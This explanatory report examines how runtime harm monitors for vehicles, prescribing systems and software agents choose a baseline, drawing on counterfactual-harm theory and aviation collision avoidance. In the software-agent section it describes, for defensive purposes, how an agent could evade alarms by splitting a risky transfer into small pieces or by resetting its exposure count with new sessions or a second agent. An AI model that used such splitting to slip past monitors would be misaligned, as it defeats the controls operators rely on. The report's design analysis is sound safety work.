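# Choosing the baseline that a runtime harm monitor compares actions against

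## What a runtime harm monitor compares

A runtime harm monitor evaluates actions as a machine proposes them or carries them out, and can warn, block the action or hand control to someone else. In a vehicle, the monitor checks each planned manoeuvre against a forecast of the surrounding traffic. If a collision looks likely, it brakes or alerts the driver. For a software agent (a program that can send messages, run commands or spend money on a user's behalf), it inspects each command before it runs and blocks one that would, say, wipe a customer database. In a prescribing system, it checks the proposed drug and dose against the patient's record and stops an order that seems likely to injure the patient.

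Each of these monitors needs a world model, a learned or hand-built simulator that predicts what follows from an action. To determine whether to raise an alarm, it also needs a baseline, the alternative course of events against which the action is compared, because an action is harmful only if it is worse than some alternative. For example, an operation that kills one patient in twenty is very harmful for people with a sore knee, but very beneficial for people who would otherwise nearly all die within the week.

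Whether an action counts as harm can depend on the baseline, as a driving case in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows. An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The system's rules give the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over after an alert, but the crash is eight seconds away, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob. Had it done nothing, the collision would have injured both drivers much more severely, so compared with that baseline, Bob is better off. But Bob says that if the car had warned him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again, unhurt. Bob and the manufacturer can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the car harmed him, because they compare his injury with different alternatives.

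A designer has four main candidates for the baseline. The default continuation is what happens if the vehicle, agent or usual care carries on as it is. Inaction means that the system does nothing from a stated moment on or, where doing nothing makes no sense, takes a safe default action such as braking or saving a draft. The best available course is the safest or most valuable set of actions possible from the present state. The human reference is what a competent person did, or would be expected to do, in the same situation. Each baseline also needs a continuation policy, which is an assumption about who acts after the first step and how. Bob's complaint, for example, assumes that he would have steered well.

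The margin is how much worse than the baseline an action must be before the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor misses a harm when it raises no alarm about an action that the operator would have wanted stopped, had they known every outcome. It raises a false alarm when it flags an action that the operator would have allowed with the same knowledge.

### Worse off than what

Moral philosophers faced this problem before engineers did. Most of them start from the counterfactual comparative account of harm, under which an action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. "Counterfactual" means that the comparison is with something that did not happen. The account sounds like common sense, but problems arise in specifying exactly what would have happened instead.

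Petersen (2020), in *Harm and Criminalization*, sorts the possible baselines into temporal baselines, "baselines from mankind" and counterfactual baselines. Petersen prefers the counterfactual kind but grants that it too has awkward implications. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, tests a similar list against cases that also apply fairly well to monitors.

The first option is the temporal baseline, which compares a person's state after an action with their state before it. If a patient with a worsening disease gets a treatment that slows the decline without stopping it, the patient still ends up worse off than before. The temporal baseline therefore counts the treatment as a harm, although the disease did the damage. A hospital monitor using this baseline would sound an alarm at every such treatment, even though the treatment helps the patient.

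Comparing an action with what would otherwise have happened handles that case correctly but gives the wrong answer in another, from Norcross (2005), *Harming In Context*. A man in a rage chokes a philosopher. Without the techniques he learned in anger management, he would have dismembered the philosopher. Since the likely alternative was worse, this comparison does not count the choking as a harm. Immerman attributes the error to using a comparison point that was itself a harm, and argues that a good baseline should be neutral.

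One could try to secure neutrality by comparing the action with what the agent was morally obliged to do. This handles the choking case and also neglect, since an owner who starves a dog leaves it worse off than a dutiful owner would. But a moral baseline misses harm that the agent was obliged to cause. Suppose a parent throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack a toddler, and the rock injures the dog. The parent did what duty required, so the comparison shows no harm, even though the dog was plainly harmed.

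Immerman proposes comparing the action with the agent's having done nothing to the person. Johansson and Risberg reply in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that this account faces fatal problems when an agent performs several actions at once, as a vehicle ordinarily does when it steers and brakes together. Norcross objects with a different case, in which an agent faces a panel of 100 buttons and a victim's suffering depends on which one the agent presses. The victim will not suffer at all if the agent presses button 0, will suffer terribly if the agent presses button 99, and will suffer a tiny bit more than that if the agent presses nothing. The agent presses 99, which benefits the victim compared with inactivity but is a very serious harm compared with the best option, which would have required no more effort or risk from the agent. Norcross (2025), *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*,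 adds a bystander who would have pressed 0 had the agent been absent, so comparing with "the agent does nothing" and comparing with "the agent is not there" also give opposite verdicts.

Norcross concludes that "harm" means making someone worse off than under the appropriate alternative, and that the conversation in which people use the word determines which alternative that is. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston defends the standard account against this view, arguing that speakers take the word to depend on the act and its effects, regardless of who is talking. This report doesn't need to settle that dispute. A monitor has no conversation to draw on, so if context supplies the baseline among people, an engineer has to supply it in the monitor's specification.

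### Harm against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual comparative account into a formula. They used a structural causal model so that they could ask what would have happened to a particular patient rather than to patients in general.

Such a model is a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the modeller has left out, such as a patient's genes or a pedestrian's mood. Once the noise terms have values, the equations determine every other variable. To represent an intervention, the modeller replaces one equation, for instance by setting the drug to "none" regardless of what the doctor would have chosen. To compute a counterfactual, the modeller first works out which noise values are consistent with what actually happened,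 then keeps those values, replaces the equation for the action and runs the equations again. This gives the outcome for the same patient, with the same unobserved traits, under a different treatment.

Let *a* be the action, *x* the context, *y* the outcome and *U* the affected person's utility, a number for how good the result is for them. Let *ā* be the default action, which plays the part of the baseline. The harm that *a* did, once the outcome has come in, is

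h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over the outcomes *y\** that the default could have produced in this case (for continuous outcomes it becomes an integral). In words: take each outcome the default might have led to, weight it by its probability given what was actually observed, and count the shortfall wherever the default would have been better. Where the default would have been worse, the "max" enters a zero, so good luck in one case never pays for damage in another. Benefit, *b*, has the same formula with the subtraction reversed.

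A monitor has to judge before the outcome is in, so it averages *h* over the outcomes that the action may produce. This average is the counterfactual harm: the expected loss, counted only over the cases in which the baseline would have turned out better. It differs from the net difference, which is the average risk under the action minus the average risk under the baseline. A theorem in the same paper connects the two ways of counting:

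E(U | a, x) − E(U | ā, x) = E(b | a, x) − E(h | a, x)

The difference in expected utility between an action and the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. In any single case, the benefit term minus the harm term is the utility under the action minus the utility under the default, because one of the two "max" terms is always zero. Averaging over cases gives the theorem. Adding the same amount to both expected benefit and expected harm leaves the difference in expected utility unchanged, so that difference alone does not show how large either one is.

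The paper's main example uses this gap. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the disease in the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. To compute the harm, Richens and colleagues assume three hidden traits that occur independently: half of all patients are robust and recover untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2.

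Under Treatment 1, a patient dies only if they are both resistant and not robust, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so 80% recover. Under Treatment 2, only allergic patients die, so 80% recover again. But the treatments differ in how many patients die who would have lived without treatment. Treatment 1 has no such patients, because anyone who dies on it is not robust and would have died anyway. Under Treatment 2, these are the patients who are both robust and allergic, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the total. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the same three traits also determine the benefits.

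| Compared with no treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate (untreated: 50%) | 80% | 80% |
| Expected benefit | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.1 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A monitor that measures the net difference raises no alarm about either treatment, since each cuts mortality by 30 percentage points. A monitor that measures counterfactual harm, with a margin below 0.1, raises an alarm about Treatment 2 alone. Richens and colleagues think doctors would prefer the second monitor, since doctors favour the treatment that never kills a patient who would have lived. That may not settle the question, because Treatment 2 also rescues ten more patients in every hundred from the disease. The extra weight given to harm is a separate setting, which the paper calls harm aversion and writes as λ in an adjusted utility, U − λh. This setting can matter a good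 deal in practice. In the paper's model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default, a dose somewhat below the most effective one removes 90% of the expected harm and loses only 2% of the treatment effect.

All these figures depend on the default being "no treatment". If clinical guidelines require Treatment 1 and a doctor gives nothing, the natural default is Treatment 1, and by the same arithmetic the omission has an expected harm of 0.3. If each treatment is compared against the other, each harms 16% of patients, since 20% die on either one and the other would have saved 80% of those. Richens and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing the default and leave it to the practitioner, much as someone who runs a drug trial has to choose the control arm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the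 expert's unaided prediction as the baseline, so the support system can do harm only where the expert would have been right alone.

Letting the default move from one comparison to the next can leave most people worse off than they were under the original default, as Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show in *Counterfactual Harm* with an invented tuberculosis example. Untreated, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with extensively drug-resistant disease. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a milder form of resistance. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. So a hospital that switches whenever a new drug helps at least as many patients as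 it harms will switch to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave between two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would.

Sawant and Stensrud take this as a reason to drop counterfactual harm and compare expected utilities instead. The example supports a narrower conclusion, because it counts how many patients lose and ignores how much they lose. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these as the harm rate and the harm value. Scoring the six possible outcomes from 1 to 6 and weighting benefit and harm equally by size reduces every comparison to a difference of averages, by the theorem above. All three options average 3.5, so the circle becomes a tie. Holding the baseline fixed at "no treatment" also removes the circle, because each drug then has a single harm figure. A monitor whose baseline is whatever the system is currently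 doing has, by default, neither a fixed baseline nor this equal weighting.

### Harm against a default level of utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern think that a default action is the wrong thing to fix. Their definition fixes a default utility *d* instead, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if two conditions hold: the outcome is worse for the person than *d*, and the action, rather than some alternative action, caused that outcome rather than a better one. A waiter who gets no tip has suffered harm in the United States, where tips are a normal part of income, and has suffered none in a European country where nobody expects them. The events are identical and only *d* has changed. In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), *Quantifying Harm*, the amount of harm relative to one alternative is

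max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

where *o* is the actual outcome and *o′* the outcome under the alternative. The harm of the action is the largest such figure over all the alternatives.

With no treatment as the default, the definition from Richens and colleagues counts 0% of patients as harmed by Treatment 1 and 10% as harmed by Treatment 2. The definition from Beckers and colleagues gives 16% and 20%. The 16% are the patients who die on Treatment 1 and would have lived on Treatment 2, the same group as when each treatment was the other's baseline. A plain count of avoidable deaths would give 16% for Treatment 2 as well, because 4% of patients are allergic to it and would have died under either other option. The 20% presumably includes those patients because the drug killed them, not the disease. Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's notion of causation, which is based on what would have happened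 with some other facts held as they actually were. The drug can therefore count as the cause of death even if the patient would have died without it.

Critics of using a default action as the baseline object mainly that whoever performs that action can never be counted as doing harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the drug that the guidelines recommend, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original complaint. If following the guidelines is the default, the action and the baseline are the same, so the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the zero comes from comparing an action with itself and doesn't imply moral approval, and that anyone who wants to know what the drug did should set the default to no treatment. The logic is fair, but a monitor that runs with one fixed default still can't detect harm from the default action, because nobody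 is on hand to choose a different baseline.

Richens and colleagues object, in turn, that Halpern's definition finds harm where there is none. Suppose a soldier is drowning and an officer on the bank could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer stays put. The officer stays and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. But the first sharpshooter did not fire, and Halpern's definition permits holding that fact fixed while imagining the rescue. The soldier then survives, so the officer's staying put counts as harm. Richens and colleagues also object to taking the largest harm figure over all alternatives, because this compares each patient's treatment with the best option for that patient, which a doctor usually cannot know in advance. Doctors ordinarily call a drug less effective if it works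 less well than another for some group, and harmful only if it does worse than no treatment.

Applying the definition of Beckers and colleagues also poses a practical difficulty, because it requires searching through the alternative actions and the sets of facts to hold fixed. They concede that the general problem is intractable, but they expect real models of harm to have so few variables and values that checking every possibility is feasible. That seems right for a prescribing system with three options. But a vehicle can steer at any angle in a continuous range, so a monitor cannot check every alternative.

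## Writing down the comparison before building the monitor

The definition of harm from Richens and colleagues needs the designer to supply a default action, and the one from Beckers and colleagues needs a default utility. A designer who builds the monitor before writing down the comparison tends to choose inputs like these by accident. For instance, a programmer might stop the simulator after five seconds to save computing time, and the monitor would then count only the harm that occurs within those five seconds.

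Choosing the comparison late also invites disputes. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses an AI system to find tumours in brain scans. The system is more accurate than human readers overall, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a person had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. By then, each side has an obvious reason to prefer its own comparison. A specification written beforehand would at least show which one the hospital had accepted.

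### Six choices to fix

| Choice | What goes wrong if the designer leaves it open |
|---|---|
| Whose outcome counts | The monitor approves an action that protects a passenger by endangering pedestrians |
| What counts as one action | Ten small transfers pass, although one large transfer would have raised an alarm |
| Time horizon | Damage that arrives after the forecast ends counts as zero |
| Baseline | Each party to a dispute picks the alternative that suits it |
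| Continuation policy | The forecast relies on a skilled rescue that nobody will perform |
| Margin | Tiny forecasting errors set off alarms, or someone raises the margin until the alarms stop |

Whose outcomes a monitor counts can determine which actions it can flag. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) describes a judge who can harm the public, through a decision that leads to a crime, or harm the arrestee, through unnecessary supervision or detention. A monitor that counted only harm to the public would never flag the harshest decision, because in the paper's model that decision prevents all crime. Adding up the harm to everyone causes a different problem, because the total doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The totals are equal, but most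 people would object far more if all 1,000 came from one poor minority than if they had been picked by chance.

For software agents, the hardest item to define is often what counts as one action. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an agent for the risk of each action, as an insurer charges a premium. Chen counts something as an action only if it changes something outside the agent, such as a ledger, a database or someone's inbox, and the agent can't freely and instantly undo it. Sending an email counts, but the agent's internal reasoning doesn't.

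An agent could still avoid alarms by splitting a risky action into small pieces. Chen's remedy is to make the charge depend on accumulated exposure *E*. An action that adds Δ*E* costs

Φ(*E* + Δ*E*) − Φ(*E*)

where Φ is a function that rises with exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that Φ is the square of the total sent, in thousands of dollars. One transfer of $10,000 then costs 100. Ten transfers of $1,000 cost 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which also add up to 100. A margin of 20 per action would still let all ten through, so the margin has to apply to the running total. The designer must also say when a new total begins. If opening a new session or using a second agent resets the count, splitting works again. Chen therefore defines the unit of counting by such things as the legal entity, a rolling time window and the category of action.

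The baseline needs to be set in advance because, as *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) states, "harm is inherently relative". *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows a designer to name one reference action or take the reference from an existing policy. Chen adds that the operator must not choose the safe default after seeing the charge, since they could then pick whichever default gave the action the lowest charge. Chen also lists two other inputs: the set of world models the monitor may use, and the rule that turns a spread of possible losses into a single risk figure.

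The continuation policy is easy to overlook because it concerns what happens after the action being judged. Richens and colleagues give the example of a badly designed drug trial in which the untreated patients receive additional care. Comparing the two groups directly mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of the extra care, so the drug looks less useful than it is. A monitor's comparison has the same error if it includes close human oversight after the baseline but not after the action. The assumption about oversight matters most when someone can later repair the damage. It matters much less when an agent permanently deletes the only copy of a database, because the loss is much the same whoever takes over.

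### Counting errors without assuming a baseline

The specification also needs a way to count the monitor's mistakes that can reveal a poor choice of baseline. Counting an alarm as correct whenever the action really was worse than the baseline measures only the quality of the world model, because a monitor with perfect forecasts would get a perfect score with any baseline, even an absurd one.

This is why the definitions of missed harm and false alarm refer to what a fully informed operator would have wanted, not to the baseline. For a sample of situations, a panel can review what happened and the best available estimates of what else could have happened, and record its verdicts before learning which monitors raised alarms. The same verdicts can then be used to score monitors with different baselines.

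Reviewers also make comparisons, but they can weigh several alternatives and explain why one matters more in a particular case. They can't observe what would have happened under the alternatives, so their verdicts only approximate the ideal. If reviewers often disagree, the operator has probably not decided what the monitor is for, and error rates will mean little until that changes. A single missed harm may be nobody's fault, because a sound forecast can precede a bad result, so error counts are informative only over many cases.

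### A delivery vehicle meets an obstacle

In this invented example, a delivery vehicle comes round a bend and finds a fallen tree blocking half of its lane. Its planning software proposes to steer past the tree. In every 1,000 such situations, steering past injures 20 people, holding course injures 60, and stopping in the lane injures 30, because traffic behind runs into the vehicle. The best available course, which is to brake early and pass slowly once the other lane is clear, injures 5. A competent human driver injures 15.

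A moving vehicle can't do nothing, so stopping in the lane serves as the inaction baseline. The margin is 10, so the monitor raises an alarm when an action injures over 10 more people per 1,000 situations than the baseline does. The table gives the net difference and the verdict for three actions the planner might propose.

| Proposed action | Default continuation (60) | Inaction: stop in lane (30) | Best available course (5) | Human reference (15) |
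|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer past (20) | −40, no alarm | −10, no alarm | +15, **alarm** | +5, no alarm |
| Stop in lane (30) | −30, no alarm | 0, no alarm | +25, **alarm** | +15, **alarm** |
| Hold course (60) | 0, no alarm | +30, **alarm** | +55, **alarm** | +45, **alarm** |

Only the best-course baseline flags steering past. An operator who thinks 20 injuries are unacceptable when 5 were achievable will say the other three baselines missed a harm, while one who is content with anything close to human driving will call the alarm false. The table doesn't show which of them is right, so the operator's judgement has to come from outside it.

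The baseline and the margin together set a limit on injuries. With a margin of 10, the limits are 70 for the default continuation, 40 for inaction, 15 for the best available course and 25 for the human reference. Raising the best-course margin to 20 would also give a limit of 25, so the best-course and human-reference monitors would agree about every proposal in this situation. They would disagree in others. In fog, for example, the best course might injure 30 people and a competent human 70, so the limits would be 50 and 80. The choice of baseline therefore determines how the limit changes with circumstances, and a margin tuned on clear days may be badly wrong in fog.

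The two zeros in the table show a more serious weakness. A monitor can never flag the action it uses as its baseline, because it compares that action with itself. Holding course is the most dangerous of the three proposals, yet a monitor that uses the default continuation never flags it, because it compares 60 with 60. A monitor that uses inaction never flags stopping. The doctor who followed the guidelines had a measured harm of zero for the same reason, and Richens and colleagues prove that this holds for the baseline action in every causal model. Better sensors or a better world model won't help, since the forecasts in the example are already exact.

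The rule does no damage when the baseline is the best available course, because nothing safer was possible. With any other baseline, the designer should ask what happens when the baseline itself is the dangerous option. If a vehicle's most likely failure is to carry on towards an obstacle, the default continuation can't be its only baseline. A second baseline or an absolute cap would cover this case. For example, a cap of 50 injuries per 1,000 would catch holding course regardless of the comparison.

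### Which quantity should trigger the alarm

The table uses the net difference, which hides who gets hurt. Suppose that each situation puts one person at risk, and that 8 of the 20 people injured by steering past would have been unhurt had the vehicle stopped. The rest follows by subtraction:

| Per 1,000 situations | Injured if the vehicle stops | Unhurt if the vehicle stops |
|---|---|---|
| Injured if it steers past | 12 | 8 |
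| Unhurt if it steers past | 18 | 962 |

Compared with stopping, steering past has a net difference of 20 − 30 = −10, so it looks clearly better. Its counterfactual harm is 8, if each injury counts as a loss of one. With the margin of 10, a monitor using either quantity would raise no alarm. With a margin of 5, only a monitor using counterfactual harm would raise one.

If that alarm makes the vehicle stop, injuries rise from 20 to 30. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, argue that treatment policies chosen to minimise counterfactual harm will in general lead to more deaths. Choosing policies this way amounts to minimising deaths under extra constraints, which can never lower the minimum. They also argue that medical practice mostly follows averages. A doctor who prescribes a treatment that trials have found no worse than the standard one meets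 the standard of care, even if some patients die who would have lived on the standard one.

Defenders of counterfactual harm can reply that the injuries aren't equivalent, because the 8 people were safe until the vehicle swerved, while the other 18 were in danger from the obstacle and the traffic. The disagreement is about harm aversion, the extra weight that an inflicted injury deserves. Steering past prevents 18 injuries and inflicts 8, so it is better than stopping unless an inflicted injury counts for more than 18/8 = 2.25 prevented ones. An operator who wants the alarm should be willing to defend a weight above 2.25.

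The net difference is the better default trigger when the operator is responsible for the total number of injuries and the people at risk are in similar positions. Counterfactual harm should have a separate alarm for actions that move danger onto people who were not exposed to it and had not accepted it. Many operators would want to know, for example, if the 8 were pedestrians on the pavement and the 18 were in vehicles on the road. The law supports using counterfactual harm less than it seems to. Courts in US malpractice cases ask whether the patient would have been unhurt "but for" the doctor's action, but Sarvet and Stensrud read this test as requiring certainty, not just a high probability. When the outcomes are certain, averages give the same answer as the counterfactual comparison.

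Measuring counterfactual harm also requires more knowledge. The designer could get the 20 and the 30 from accident statistics, but those statistics are compatible with any counterfactual harm from 0 to 20. The 8 has to come from a causal model, and the designer should use it as a trigger only if that model is trustworthy.

*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* suggests maximising overall benefit while keeping individual harm below an acceptable level. A monitor can apply this by using a margin for the net difference and a separate ceiling for counterfactual harm. When an action exceeds only the ceiling, human review is usually more sensible than automatic blocking, because the baseline may injure more people in total, as stopping does here.

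### Judging the action and judging the intervention

A monitor can correctly flag an action as worse than its baseline and still cause more harm by intervening. Suppose the baseline is the best available course, which injures 5 people, and the monitor flags steering past, which injures 20. If the monitor can intervene only by triggering an emergency stop, it will replace an action that injures 20 with one that injures 30. Deciding whether to intervene requires comparing steering past with the emergency stop, rather than with the best available course.

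Under this baseline, the answer to both questions is yes for holding course, because an emergency stop cuts injuries from 60 to 30. The opposite mismatch can also occur. Under the human reference, steering past stays within the margin and raises no alarm, even though handing over in time to an alert, competent driver would reduce injuries from 20 to 15.

Designers easily confuse the two questions because a single risk score often drives both the alarm and the response. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that a monitor could accurately predict software agents' failures and still make the agents fail more often by interrupting them. *RESCUE* (2026) answers the second question directly by restoring a robot to the same saved state many times and running each possible intervention forward.

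The two questions are the same when the intervention is the baseline. In Chen's system, the safe default for sending an email is saving a draft. If the monitor responds to a risky email by saving a draft, then comparing the email with the draft also shows what the intervention would achieve. But the system may instead block the action or ask a human for approval, and the comparison doesn't cover the consequences of either. Chen therefore doesn't claim that such controls improve outcomes overall. An agent may have no safer way to do the job and refuse it, or the risk charged to its actions may push it towards worse results elsewhere. Chen proves only that, if the risk estimates are high enough, the total risk charged to the actions that go ahead stays within a budget set at the start.

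The specification should therefore state what the monitor will do after an alarm and include a separate forecast for that response. The forecast has to start when the intervention takes effect. Stopping injures 30 people per 1,000 if the vehicle is still in its own lane, but it could injure many more if the vehicle is already halfway into the oncoming lane.

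## Comparing with the default continuation

The default continuation is usually the easiest baseline to compute, because the designer only has to forecast the course that the vehicle, agent or patient is already on. It requires no search for better actions and no records of what skilled people did. It also separates the losses that an action causes from those that would have happened anyway. Its main weakness is that a monitor using it can never flag the present course, as with the delivery vehicle that held course.

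### Three ways to compute it

The simplest method is straight-line extrapolation, which assumes that everything keeps its present velocity. On a road, this gives the time to collision: the gap divided by the closing speed. A car doing 25 metres per second, 60 metres behind a lorry doing 10, closes the gap at 15 metres per second, so its time to collision is 4 seconds. When two objects can pass each other without touching, the monitor also needs to know how close they will come. If **r** is their relative position and **v** their relative velocity, the time to closest approach and the miss distance are

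t* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²  and  d = |**r** + **v** t*|

Assuming that cars hold their speed takes almost no computing power, but real drivers speed up and brake. Two cars both travelling at 25 metres per second, 20 metres apart, have a closing speed of zero and therefore an infinite time to collision. If the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the driver behind doesn't react, they collide about 2.6 seconds later. The opposite error occurs when a driver approaches a queue at a red light, because the time to collision is short even though the driver is about to brake as usual.

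A rollout of the current policy can avoid that false alarm. A policy is the rule or model that picks the system's next action. The world model predicts the state that follows, the policy picks again, and so on until the time horizon. Averaging over many such runs gives an expected loss. Let J(s, a) be the expected loss if the system takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy π. With a margin *m*, the monitor raises an alarm if

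J(s, a) − J(s, π(s)) > m

A rollout takes more computation than a straight-line extrapolation, and its accuracy is limited by the world model, but it can include the policy's braking at the red light. However, the formula gives zero whenever the proposed action is the policy's own choice, *a* = π(s).

In medicine, nobody can write down the policy, because it consists of the habits of many doctors. Designers instead estimate the continuation from records of what happened to similar patients under usual care. Those records include the effects of everything doctors did later, which makes them convenient but easy to misread.

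### Losses that were coming anyway

Richens and colleagues show the advantage of this baseline with an example they call the assistant paradox. Alice has invested $80 in the stock market, and her return follows a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor *K* from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80.

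An assistant that maximises expected return chooses *K* = 20. Alice can then expect $2,000, but she loses $2,000 in cases where she would otherwise have lost $100. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts some multiple of the variance from the expected return, never makes the clever trade, whatever the multiple. Once the multiple exceeds 0.0032, it cancels the investment instead. This is strange, since the trade leaves Alice $10 better off whatever the market does. But the trade doesn't remove the market risk, and the variance penalty applies to all of that risk, even though Alice had accepted it before the assistant did anything.

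Making "leave the investment alone" the baseline removes that charge. Applying the formula for counterfactual harm to Alice's options gives these figures:

| Option | Expected return | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone (*K* = 1) | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Clever trade | $110 | $10 | $0 |
| Cancel | $80 | $31 | $51 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $2,058 | $158 |

Cancelling harms Alice whenever the market would have paid her more than $80, even though it looks cautious. An assistant that measures harm against this baseline never cancels. It multiplies the investment by 20 if its harm aversion λ is below about 12, and makes the clever trade if λ is higher.

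But the argument depends on the default continuation being acceptable. Suppose Alice had unknowingly put her $80 into a fraudulent fund that was about to lose all of it. Leaving the money there would still count as zero harm, so the monitor would not flag an assistant that detected the fraud and did nothing.

### Aircraft that were about to level off

Large airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and can instruct them to climb, descend or level off. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The system projects the paths of both aircraft, assuming constant velocity. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance fall below their thresholds, it issues a traffic alert or, when the threat is more serious, an instruction to manoeuvre. To choose the instruction,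 it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond, and selects the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then selects the weakest instruction in that direction that achieves the required separation.

TCAS II can flag an aircraft for continuing on its current path because it tests the extrapolated path against fixed thresholds, which work like the absolute cap on injuries in the delivery-vehicle example. A monitor that used the continuation as its only baseline could not do this.

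The extrapolation causes false alarms when pilots are about to change course. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, or 50 feet per second, and its pilots intend to level off in another 500 feet, as air traffic control has instructed. A second aircraft is flying level 1,000 feet above that altitude. The airliner will level off in 10 seconds and keep a normal separation, but if it kept climbing at the same rate, it would reach the other aircraft's altitude in 30 seconds. If the two are also converging horizontally, TCAS II may issue an instruction to level off, which the pilots were going to do anyway.

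Such alarms are common. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80% of TCAS alerts came during normal operations, based on US Federal Aviation Administration monitoring of 21 busy terminal areas. About half (51%) involved aircraft that were keeping a standard 500 feet of vertical separation by sight, and another 6% involved the 1,000-foot separation that controllers maintain, as in the example above. European monitoring has also found frequent alerts when aircraft level off.

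Straight-line projections can also make the advice fail, because they assume that pilots will follow it. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS II told one crew to climb and the other to descend. Air traffic control had already told the first crew to descend, and the crew followed that instruction instead. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. The system had the wrong continuation policy, and Katz and colleagues count the fixed assumptions in its logic as a factor in the accident.

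#### What changed in ACAS X

The FAA began formal research on a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), in 2009. ACAS X uses many possible paths, each with a probability, instead of one straight line. In an example from Aerospace America, flying straight on without accelerating might be the most likely state one second ahead, with small accelerations and decelerations less likely. Each of those states leads to a range of possible states a second later.

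Holland and colleagues compared the two systems in simulation. ACAS X had a 59% lower collision risk and raised 59% fewer alerts overall, including 28% fewer disruptive ones, which are instructions to climb or descend. (One passage in the paper gives 50% for the overall alert rate, but the abstract and summary table both give 59%.) In encounters where aircraft level off 1,000 feet apart, ACAS X raised fewer than half as many alerts as the other system.

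In one encounter, an airliner was descending towards its planned altitude while another aircraft climbed and then levelled off. TCAS II issued instructions to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then to climb, and then to level off. ACAS X issued a single instruction slightly later, to level off, which is what the pilots intended to do.

Better prediction can't explain all of the improvement over TCAS II, because ACAS X changed two other things. TCAS II works from a single estimate of where each aircraft is, whereas ACAS X uses a set of weighted estimates that reflects sensor error. ACAS X also chooses its advice differently. Its designers assign penalties to near-collisions, alerts and reversals of advice, and a computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the instruction with the lowest total penalty in every situation.

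The first version of ACAS X reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS II, including ten reversals within 21 seconds in one encounter. The first three versions also raised fewer alerts overall but more disruptive ones. The designers fixed these problems mainly by changing the penalties the system assigns to different outcomes. ACAS X still has no information about the pilots' intentions, such as the altitude at which they plan to level off. The variables in its vertical logic are the relative altitude, both vertical speeds, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

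The collision figures are probably more reliable than the alert figures. Holland and colleagues estimated collision risk from millions of encounters generated by a model of US air traffic. For alerts, they replayed over 100,000 recorded encounters from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories. If those recordings contain only encounters in which TCAS II issued an advisory, the alert figures omit any alerts that ACAS X would issue in encounters where TCAS II issued none.

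The default continuation is also a good baseline for judging the monitor itself, as the safety results show. The simulator can run the same encounter with and without the system, so the evaluators can count counterfactual harm directly. They call a near-collision "induced" if it happens only because of the system, and "unresolved" if it happens either way. Of every 100 near-collisions that would occur without any system, about 1.9 remain unresolved with TCAS II, and the system induces 1.6 new ones. With ACAS X, about 0.7 remain unresolved and the system induces 0.8. ACAS X is therefore much safer overall, but it creates over half of the remaining risk, which a total alone would not show.

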